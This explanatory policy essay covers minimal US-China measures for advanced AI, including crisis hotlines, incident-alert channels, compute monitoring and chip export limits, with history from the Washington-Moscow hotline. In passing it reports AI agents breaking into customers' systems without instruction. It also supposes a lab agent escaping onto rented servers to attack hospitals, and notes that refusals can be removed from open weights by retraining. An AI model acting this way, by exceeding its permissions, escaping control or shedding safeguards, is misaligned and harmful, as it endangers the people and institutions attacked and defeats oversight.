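# Minimal international measures for advanced AI: hotlines, compute monitoring and export limits

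## Why governments are looking at small measures, and which accidents these are meant to prevent

Minimal international measures for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are steps that governments can take to make an AI disaster less likely without a comprehensive treaty, deep trust or inspection of each other's secrets. They include hotlines between capitals, rules for warning another government about a dangerous incident, declared limits on military use, and ways to find out where large amounts of computing power are located. Export limits on AI chips are usually grouped with these measures, although they work differently. "Accidents" here means large-scale harms that no government intended.

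These measures mostly concern the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. An accident could start elsewhere, but an agreement without these two countries would cover very little of the world's advanced AI.

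### Models, chips and two kinds of agreement

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. One example is Mythos, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company considered it too destabilising for computer security to release to the public, according to contributors to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an exchange among China specialists. Developers train such models by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model does its tasks well. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek is known for releasing open-weight models. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot recall an open one.

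Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in either chips or arithmetic operations. Converting between the two is easy. An Nvidia H100-class chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. Rules that apply above a certain number of operations therefore apply, roughly, to whoever has a great many chips.

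Governments that want to reduce the danger a technology poses between them can draw on two older traditions, arms control and confidence-building. Arms control limits what states may have and includes verification. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each side's inspectors watched the other destroy them. Confidence-building tries to prevent misunderstandings between states without limiting their weapons. In a 1988 agreement that eliminated no missiles, the same two governments promised at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that a test would not be mistaken for the start of a war.

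Most minimal measures for AI are similar in kind to launch notices. A few of the compute measures are closer to verification, since they would show each side roughly what the other has, but there is no agreed limit that this information could help enforce.

### Why binding limits are out of reach in late 2026

On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle "SI" ("super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) takes this wording from White House press pool reports. Trump also called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management.

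Reports differ on which adjective Trump used. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a report of the same speech by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first version rejects strong rules from any source, the second only those from international bodies. The administration's record fits both. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, and that the United States was the only country to do so. At home, an executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly disclaims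 any compulsory licence, and a government that will not license its own developers is very unlikely to let an international body do so.

Trump's stated reason for refusing joint rules is competition with China. At the end of September he said that governing AI together with President Xi Jinping would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. "We're leading now over China and everyone else," he said, and he wanted to keep that lead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Days earlier, the two leaders had agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, the White House announced (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). His objection to joint rules therefore doesn't rule out sharing warnings about incidents.

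Xi sounds more willing. In the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), he asks both countries to strengthen coordination, prevent the security risks of AI and keep it always under human control. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. But Beijing gives up little by asking for rules that would restrict the leading country most, and CSIS reads Chinese support for UN governance partly as a way to weaken American leadership. The account of the Shenzhen meeting contains no mechanism and no limit that Chinese developers would have to respect. Trump has claimed that China wants no guardrails either. Before the September summit he wrote, "Our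 guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, and added that leaving AI where it was is "China's position also" (*Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, Naharnet, 2026). His claim fits poorly with what Xi says in public, but it is hard to refute while Xi has not said which limits he would accept.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and then said of the word "minimum" that "we didn't get into the definition". Both quotations come from an unsigned summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), whose headline reports an agreement that the quotations do not establish. The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump had said that he and Xi discussed "standard guardrails", and Gizmodo's *Trump Says He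 Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objected that no such standard exists. I would call this a shared interest without defined content rather than an agreement, and small measures are the obvious candidates to supply that content.

International forums are not filling this gap either. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states represented, the United States at working level. Tanner and colleagues report that a second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and that the current mandate covers no further ones. The scientific panel that advises it chose not to recommend policies. Military uses of AI are outside its remit, as CSIS notes, which removes some of the most dangerous accidents from the agenda. China is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, and 29 countries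 signed its founding agreement in July. The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the summer. None of these bodies gives the United States and China a place to negotiate limits on each other.

Proposals for a full treaty exist, but even two willing governments would have trouble verifying compliance. Inspectors can count missiles because they are large, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A laboratory could show inspectors one copy and keep another. Inspectors also cannot tell what a model can do by reading its parameters. That takes long tests on the running system, and the developer can retrain the model the day after the tests end. Handing over the parameters would help with testing, but it would also give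 the recipient the model. Chips are easier to monitor because they sit in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, which is why many proposals start from compute.

Despite these obstacles, governments are still considering small measures because the risks have become harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into customers' computer systems without being instructed to. In a September poll cited by KSL, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The two governments also share some fears. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), each has an interest in keeping rogue systems from getting loose, even if neither can count on the other to follow a norm.

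### Four routes to an accidental catastrophe

An AI malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. Suppose the software steering a swarm of American naval drones fails in the Taiwan Strait and sends a dozen of them at a Chinese destroyer. Commanders in Beijing would have a few minutes to decide whether this was a malfunction or the start of a war.

The worry is older than AI, since faulty warning systems reported nonexistent missiles several times during the Cold War. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement might prevent some malfunctions, but it would be less help to an officer who sees drones approaching and cannot tell whether a person sent them.

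A dangerous system or a cyber incident could also cross a border before anyone on the other side has been warned. For example, an AI agent being tested at an American laboratory could escape, install itself on rented servers in three countries and start breaking into hospital networks. Even if the laboratory noticed within an hour, no rule would require it or the US government to warn the countries whose hospitals might be attacked next.

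The example is a more extreme version of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. The UN panel found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. This route can also lead to the previous one, because a government that finds an American AI agent in its hospitals may well assume that the American government put it there.

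Competition causes accidents more slowly, by leading developers to cut safety work. For example, a company in Shanghai might plan three months of tests on a new model, then learn that a rival in California will release a similar one in five weeks. If it drops the tests for behaviour that operators cannot stop, that behaviour could be discovered only once millions of people are using the model.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued in September against heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China". According to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump argues that winning the race would itself help to address the risks. He has a point, because a developer can stop to test its systems only if it has a comfortable lead. But the lead helps only if someone uses it to improve safety, and so far Trump has treated it as a reason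 not to require that.

The remaining danger is that people gain access to a powerful capability without safeguards. For example, a company might publish the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, after training the model to refuse requests for that help. A small group could then download the model, remove the refusals with a little further training, and get the help it wants.

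Both governments have reason to fear this, since a terrorist group with a pathogen threatens them equally. Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting the most capable models, and one ChinaFile contributor sees a small but real chance of an early deal on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The governments disagree about where the danger comes from. *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (The Star, 2026) reports American developers' complaint that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek use the output of American models to build cheaper products with fewer guardrails. Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. The developers and Bessent have a commercial or strategic interest in saying so. Beijing's view is nearly the reverse. Chinese officials asked for access to Mythos and did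 not get it, and another ChinaFile contributor expects China's leaders to be deeply worried that such a tool could be used against their country.

A hotline could plausibly help if an AI agent escapes or a government misreads a malfunction, since hours or minutes matter in those cases, but it can do almost nothing about rushed safety work or published model weights.

### Four tests for a minimal measure

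For two governments that distrust each other and do not want to slow down, a measure has a realistic chance if it passes four tests:

1. Each side gains from it even without trusting the other.
2. Neither side has to show its secrets.
3. A president or party leader can adopt it quickly.
4. If it fails, or if one side cheats, neither is worse off than before.

The missile launch notices of 1988 do well on all four criteria, but a cap on the compute used for any one model does badly. The leading country would give up more than it gained, inspectors would have to look inside data centres, and if one side cheated, the other would fall behind.

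Speed matters because the slower routes are blocked. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, and even ordinary AI legislation stalled in the Senate this autumn. But a leader can drop a quick measure as easily as he adopted it. Within one week in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, agreed to an incident channel with Xi, and then ruled out working with Xi on governing the technology.

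A measure should leave a government no worse off if it fails or the other side cheats, and this test is harder to pass than it looks. A government that relies on warnings may take silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong. If the other side is hiding an accident, that government is then worse off than it would have been with no arrangement. Designers can reduce this danger but probably not remove it. The test also favors weak promises, because if a government loses nothing when the other side breaks a promise, that promise seldom restrained the other side much.

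Export limits differ from the other measures because one side imposes them on the other. They work by leaving the other side with less than it wants, so by design they do not offer mutual gain. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had already condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers" at the UN the year before. Washington can adopt export limits, like the other measures, quickly and without a treaty. But because they need no agreement from Beijing, they also give Beijing no reason to cooperate on anything else.

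## How a crisis hotline works, and what the record shows

A crisis hotline is a link that two governments set up in advance and keep staffed so their leaders can exchange urgent messages without going through embassies. The original line between Washington and Moscow connected teleprinters (typewriters that send text down a wire), not the red telephones shown in popular films.

### From the Cuban crisis to an agreement

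In October 1962, after the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy and Premier Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that messages sometimes took many hours to arrive. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that his embassy gave its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) recounts that on 27 October Khrushchev broadcast his reply on Radio Moscow rather than wait for diplomats to deliver it. Kennedy's advisers then had two letters from him with contradictory terms and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

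The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had already suggested a direct link in 1958, and the American and Soviet governments both included a version in their 1962 disarmament proposals. But the Soviet Union offered its version only as part of a programme of general and complete disarmament, according to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed several measures that the two governments could adopt separately from that programme. Moscow accepted the link on 5 April 1963, the two sides signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

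The Washington-Moscow hotline is probably the best precedent for minimal measures. Negotiators took one useful item from a stalled package and had it working within months. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to act before the first disaster, because the proposal had made no progress for four years until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders.

The very short text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) requires each government to keep its end of the link working and to deliver any message from the other head of government promptly to its own. Neither government has to use the link or answer messages. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, think the governments probably made both optional because they worried that a hotline might weaken nuclear deterrence.

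### How a message travels

The original link was for heads of government, though advisers usually drafted the messages and the leader approved them. Operators then typed each message into a machine that combined every character with a random one from a paper tape, and a machine at the other end used an identical tape to recover the text. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and handed copies to the other's embassy. Anyone who tapped the cable could not read the messages, and a forgery typed without the right tape would come out as gibberish. The cipher machines were a commercial Norwegian model, so neither side had to reveal anything about its own codes.

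The tapes authenticated the terminal but not the person using it. When Premier Alexei Kosygin opened an exchange with President Lyndon Johnson in June 1967, the Soviet side asked more than once when Johnson would be physically present. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, described this the following year in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also remembered that the American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message therefore began that way, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

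Each leader writes in his own language, and the receiving side translates. For this purpose the two governments gave each other four sets of teleprinters in 1963. According to a press caption from that August, reproduced by the Crypto Museum, both languages were used to guard against translation errors. Having the original text also lets the recipient check the sender's exact words. When a Soviet message threatened action in 1967, Thompson checked the Russian to make sure it contained the phrase "including military".

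American translators worked in stages, first reading the Russian off in English at sight, then typing a rough version, then an official one. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, and the documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record the times to the minute. These are five of Kosygin's messages, in Washington time:

| Date | Sent from Moscow | Received at the US terminal | Reached Johnson | Total minutes |
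|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 6:07 pm | 6:10 pm | 6:15 pm | 8 |
| 7 June | 8:18 am | 8:23 am | 8:34 am | 16 |
| 8 June | 9:48 am | 10:15 am | 10:31 am | 43 |
| 8 June | 12:20 pm | 12:23 pm | 12:30 pm | 10 |
| 10 June | 8:48 am | 8:52 am | 9:05 am | 17 |

Replies took longer because people had to agree on them. Johnson's answer to the message of 10 June left Washington 34 minutes after he received it, and Kosygin once took more than eight hours. A written line between leaders is therefore fast enough to deal with an AI agent that spreads over a day, but too slow for a drone swarm that will reach a destroyer in five minutes. The officers on the spot would need their own line for that.

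The governments accepted the delay on purpose. American officials first considered a telephone. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the planners preferred text because a live conversation makes hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrases and mistranslations more likely. A leader has time to consider a written message and can show it to people who know more than he does.

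The first cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Operators at both ends have exchanged test messages every hour since the line opened. Washington's first was the sentence about the quick brown fox, and Moscow replied with a description of the setting sun. In 1971 the governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978. An accompanying agreement on accidents listed some occasions for using the line, such as missile launches that the other side might misunderstand. The *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines so that leaders could send maps and charts, and a dedicated computer network has carried email since 2008.

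### What the line did in June 1967

Until 1967 the two sides used the line mainly for tests and New Year's greetings. On the morning of 5 June, hours after war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Kosygin wrote to Johnson urging a joint effort to stop the fighting. According to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for more than six years, then learned that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House. Evidently nobody had rehearsed with the people who would need the line, although hourly tests had kept the machines ready.

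The two governments exchanged 20 messages in six days. The most useful of these concerned the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked by mistake on 8 June. The US Sixth Fleet sent aircraft to help, and Soviet commanders might have taken them for an American attack on Egypt. At 11:17 am Johnson told Kosygin about the attack and said the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin replied within about an hour that he had passed the message to Egypt's President Gamal Abdel Nasser. Walt Rostow, Johnson's adviser, said that preventing such misreadings was one reason the hotline existed. Thompson thought the message had made a big impression on the Russians.

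The same documents, which Jewish Virtual Library reprints, make the success look smaller. An American official had already telephoned the Soviet embassy at 10:15 with the same explanation, so Moscow did not depend on the hotline for it. Johnson's account was also incomplete. About an hour and a half before his message, the fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship. The fleet ordered their recall before the message went out. If Soviet intelligence had intercepted the order authorising force, the President's reassurance might have looked like a lie.

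Two days later Kosygin used the line to make a threat. He wrote that unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would act, and this might bring "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson replied calmly and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. His advisers could not tell from the messages whether Israel was still advancing, so Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, tried to reach friendly embassies in Damascus. The tension eased when televised proceedings at the UN Security Council showed that Israel had accepted cease-fire arrangements. Leaders can use a hotline for threats as well as reassurance, and Miller concludes that at this moment it made the crisis worse. That may be too harsh, since Kosygin could have sent the threat by other means and might then have waited longer for the reply.

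The hotline's speed also caused problems. On 6 June Johnson suggested a cease-fire with a withdrawal of troops. During the eight hours Moscow took to answer, the Soviet delegate in New York accepted a cease-fire without withdrawal, and Kosygin then wanted to back out of it. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline loses much of its value when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it.

### What a crisis avoided can prove

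Historians can establish what the leaders wrote in 1967, when they wrote it and how their advisers reacted, but not whether war would have followed without the line. The men who praised it, including Johnson and Kosygin, had reason to think well of their own crisis management.

Counting peaceful outcomes barely helps in judging whether a hotline prevents war. Simon and Simon know of 11 episodes in which either side used the line during the Cold War. Suppose for illustration that all were crises, and that each carried a 2% chance of war without a hotline and a 1% chance with one. All 11 would end peacefully about 90% of the time with the line and 80% without it. Halving the risk of nuclear war would be a great achievement, but the historical record would look nearly the same.

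Only the hotline messages from 1967 are readily open to scholars, and very little is known about how Soviet leaders composed theirs. The date of first use is also uncertain. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* calls Kosygin's message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one, while Taylor and Bean date the first official use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963.

The times when nobody used the line are also evidence. It went unused for more than three weeks before the 1967 war, while Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran and the danger grew. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the Soviet military did not use the line to ask whether the attack was real. A hotline is supposed to defuse this kind of accident, but an officer who suspects an attack may not want to reveal his suspicion, and may not believe the answer.

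In their later article, Simon and Simon argue that the hotline's real contribution was symbolic. By the late 1960s both governments had faster channels, but they kept using the hotline because a leader who chose it was asking the other to trust him for the length of the crisis. This would explain why leaders took its messages seriously. However, the two crises they examine, in 1967 and 1973, both ended well, so these cases cannot show how often such an appeal for trust fails.

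### The American and Chinese lines

The United States and China agreed on a line between their leaders in April 1998, although Miller found that American officials had considered proposing one as early as 1971. The two defence ministries later added a Defense Telephone Link, and a line for cyber incidents followed. The United States complains that Beijing does not answer calls on any of these lines.

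On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) cite this delay as part of a patchy record that any new alert system will have to improve on.

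On 1 April 2001 a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on Hainan island with 24 people on board. Ambassador Joseph Prueher and his staff in Beijing telephoned Chinese officials, who gave them no substantive answer for about 12 hours. China held the crew for 11 days.

The most recent of the three cases began on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, by accident according to Beijing. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked the same day for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one. No American defence secretary held a substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April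 2024, some 14 months later. Diplomats kept talking, though. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to Wang Yi, China's senior foreign policy official, the day before the shootdown and met him in Munich two weeks after it.

One exchange did work. In October 2020 American intelligence indicated that Chinese leaders feared a US attack, and General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his counterpart Li Zuocheng to reassure him. He called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Li took both calls. The public learned of them only because two journalists described them in a book, which suggests that the known record is biased toward failures, since governments have reason to complain about unanswered calls but usually keep uneventful ones secret.

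### Why the calls went unanswered

One explanation is that the Chinese officials who could answer the phone have no authority to say anything. A duty officer in Beijing who admits a fact, or even accepts an apology, may be committing the Communist Party leadership to a position it has not yet taken. This fits the first hours of the 2001 crisis quite well, when the leadership still had to find out from its own commanders what had happened. It does not fit 1999, when Clinton was trying to reach Jiang himself, or 2023, when the defence ministry deliberately refused a call.

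A collective leadership can respond quickly. The Soviet Politburo probably deliberated over most of the messages of 1967, according to Simon and Simon, but it answered the *Liberty* message in about an hour because it was already in session. On an ordinary night, leaders will not be in session. The practical remedy is for each side to name a duty officer who may always, without asking permission, confirm receipt, say who is handling the message, and promise a reply by a certain time. Washington and Moscow have had something close to this since 1987 in their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which work around the clock and carry routine notifications between experts. Regular test calls would also help, provided they sometimes reach the ministers and not just the operators.

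A government may also leave a call unanswered on purpose, to show anger, put pressure on the other side and keep it guessing. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing publicly cancelled several sets of military talks, which a lack of authority does not easily explain. Taylor and Bean report American diplomats' concern that China avoids hotlines to keep its opponents uncertain. Kurt Campbell, President Joe Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that lines to China had rung for hours in empty rooms. North Korea has also repeatedly cut its line to the South when tensions rose.

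This explanation fits the balloon case best, because the diplomats kept talking while the defence ministers did not. Duty officers cannot prevent a deliberate silence, but governments could at least treat acknowledging a warning as routine and separate from political conversation, so that answering the phone no longer looks like a concession. Habit might also help. Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such contacts last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Their model is the two militaries' maritime safety talks. Habit evidently offers limited protection, though, since Beijing cancelled those talks, among others, in 2022 and they resumed only in 2024.

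A government may also suspect that a hotline makes risky conduct safer for the other side. American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave. American officials have heard Chinese counterparts compare crisis lines to a seat belt for a driver who likes to speed. In June 2023 China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore that foreign ships and aircraft could best avoid incidents by staying away from Chinese waters and airspace.

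The argument that a hotline encourages risk-taking is serious, since people do sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. But if a working line halves the chance that an incident escalates, the number of incidents would have to more than double before the line did net harm. The United States would have to fly far more patrols, or fly them far more dangerously, and there is little sign of an effect that large. American surveillance flights resumed about five weeks after the 2001 collision, despite the unanswered calls, so China's silence does not seem to have led to much American restraint.

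That calculation will not entirely satisfy Beijing, which objects to American patrols even when they are perfectly safe. A better argument is that China needs the line too. In October 2020 the Chinese government was frightened, and it answered. The three times it did not answer, it was angry or embarrassed but had little reason to expect an attack within hours, so waiting carried little risk.

This is fairly good news for AI accidents. The seat-belt objection applies to drones on patrol but hardly to an agent that escapes from a laboratory, since no company is likely to cut its safety tests because two governments have a hotline. Beijing would also have good reason to answer a warning that an American system was loose in Chinese hospitals, but much less reason to answer questions about a Chinese system loose in American ones, because it would be the one embarrassed, as it was with the balloon.

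### Building a tougher line

Engineers have focused on a different failure, in which both sides want to talk but the equipment does not work. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, warned in 1991 that the Washington-Moscow link would not survive a nuclear exchange, when leaders would most need it to stop the fighting.

CATALINK, a proposal from a group of research organisations, is meant to fix this. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes a simple device for each leader, called the Puck, and a network called ROCCS that would carry the messages. Governments would also agree on norms and protocols for using them. According to Taylor and Bean, the designers want portable equipment, encryption and open-source technology, and the system could link several governments at once. With an open design, each government could inspect the device itself instead of having to trust a rival's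 supplier. The Norwegian cipher machines solved a similar problem in 1963.

A network linking several governments would be useful if an AI agent spread through servers in three countries, because with bilateral lines officials would have to pass the warning along one capital at a time. A separate network would also help if the agent had disrupted the ordinary ones, or if officials could no longer be sure that a voice or an email was genuine. But in 1999, 2001 and 2023, calls got through to Beijing and the people there chose not to talk or were not allowed to, so better equipment would not have changed anything.

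## What an AI incident channel must specify, and what the United States and China have agreed

A hotline lets leaders decide when to speak. An incident notification rule limits that choice because governments agree in advance which events they must report, who sends the report, how soon, and what it must contain. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government published one sentence about it, and neither has published any rules.

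### From Geneva to the Washington summit

Biden and Xi agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held only one round of talks before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

Two years later to the day, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports his view that the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* adds that he would not expect talks if China were ahead, and that he wanted to put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then take it to the rest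 of the world. Beijing had little reason to agree to that. Accident warnings are easier to agree on because the two sides can exchange them without sharing values.

By July the two governments were in dispute again. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot improperly extracted capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while building its Kimi K3 model.

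On 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang for trade talks in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the mechanism as a means of communication, nothing like a treaty, and that Greer kept chip controls out of the discussion. The American side had also reportedly planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal, and its official account of the talks listed AI-related issues among the topics but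 did not mention the proposal.

The United States and China reached an agreement within the week, but so late that some experts missed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its account shortly before midnight that day.

### Two announcements of one agreement

The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

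| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "agreed to establish", for "SI incidents" | "agree to establish", for "AI incidents" |

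The American and Chinese versions are so close that officials probably drafted them together, but they obviously differ in what they call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but Beijing did not use the term. The difference matters little as long as Washington uses the term for AI in general, but it would matter if an American official later argued that a faulty drone or a banking program is not super intelligence and so falls outside the agreement.

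A bigger change happened between 20 and 25 September. Bessent had proposed a notification mechanism limited to incidents that could affect national security, but the leaders agreed on a communication channel for incidents of any kind. A notification mechanism suggests a duty to notify, whereas governments can have a communication channel for years without using it. Neither government has explained the change.

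Xinhua's list ends with a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". A drone swarm malfunction near a Chinese destroyer could therefore fall under the military memorandum, the AI channel, both or neither.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's released text. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, keep human judgment in command, and set up a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. He also warned that "our interests will not always coincide", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and did not commit to slowing anything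 down. Shi and Liu's Xinhua report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentioned the dialogue but not the channel. The omission may not be significant, because the report was a short piece about a gala dinner. China has spoken warmly of the dialogue, calling it an "important pathway" in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

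A week after the speech, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) lists these gaps and adds that the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange. It is unclear whether the dialogue met before the month ended.

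### What counts as an incident

EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks the missing criteria are the main danger. He argues that without a shared idea of when an incident deserves notice, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem in 1971, when they wrote their agreement on nuclear accidents. It requires each government to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Because "unexplained" incidents are included, a government cannot wait for an investigation to find the cause before it reports. Each government must also notify the other when its warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if the event could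 create a risk of war.

Health officials use a more mechanical test. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a government asks four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). For a few diseases, such as smallpox, it must report even a single case, whatever the answers.

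For AI, a single automatic trigger for reporting would cover most of what the two governments need. A government would report when an AI system has acted on computers or equipment in the other country without its operator intending it, or when the operator cannot rule this out. Officials can apply this test quickly at any hour without judging how intelligent the system is.

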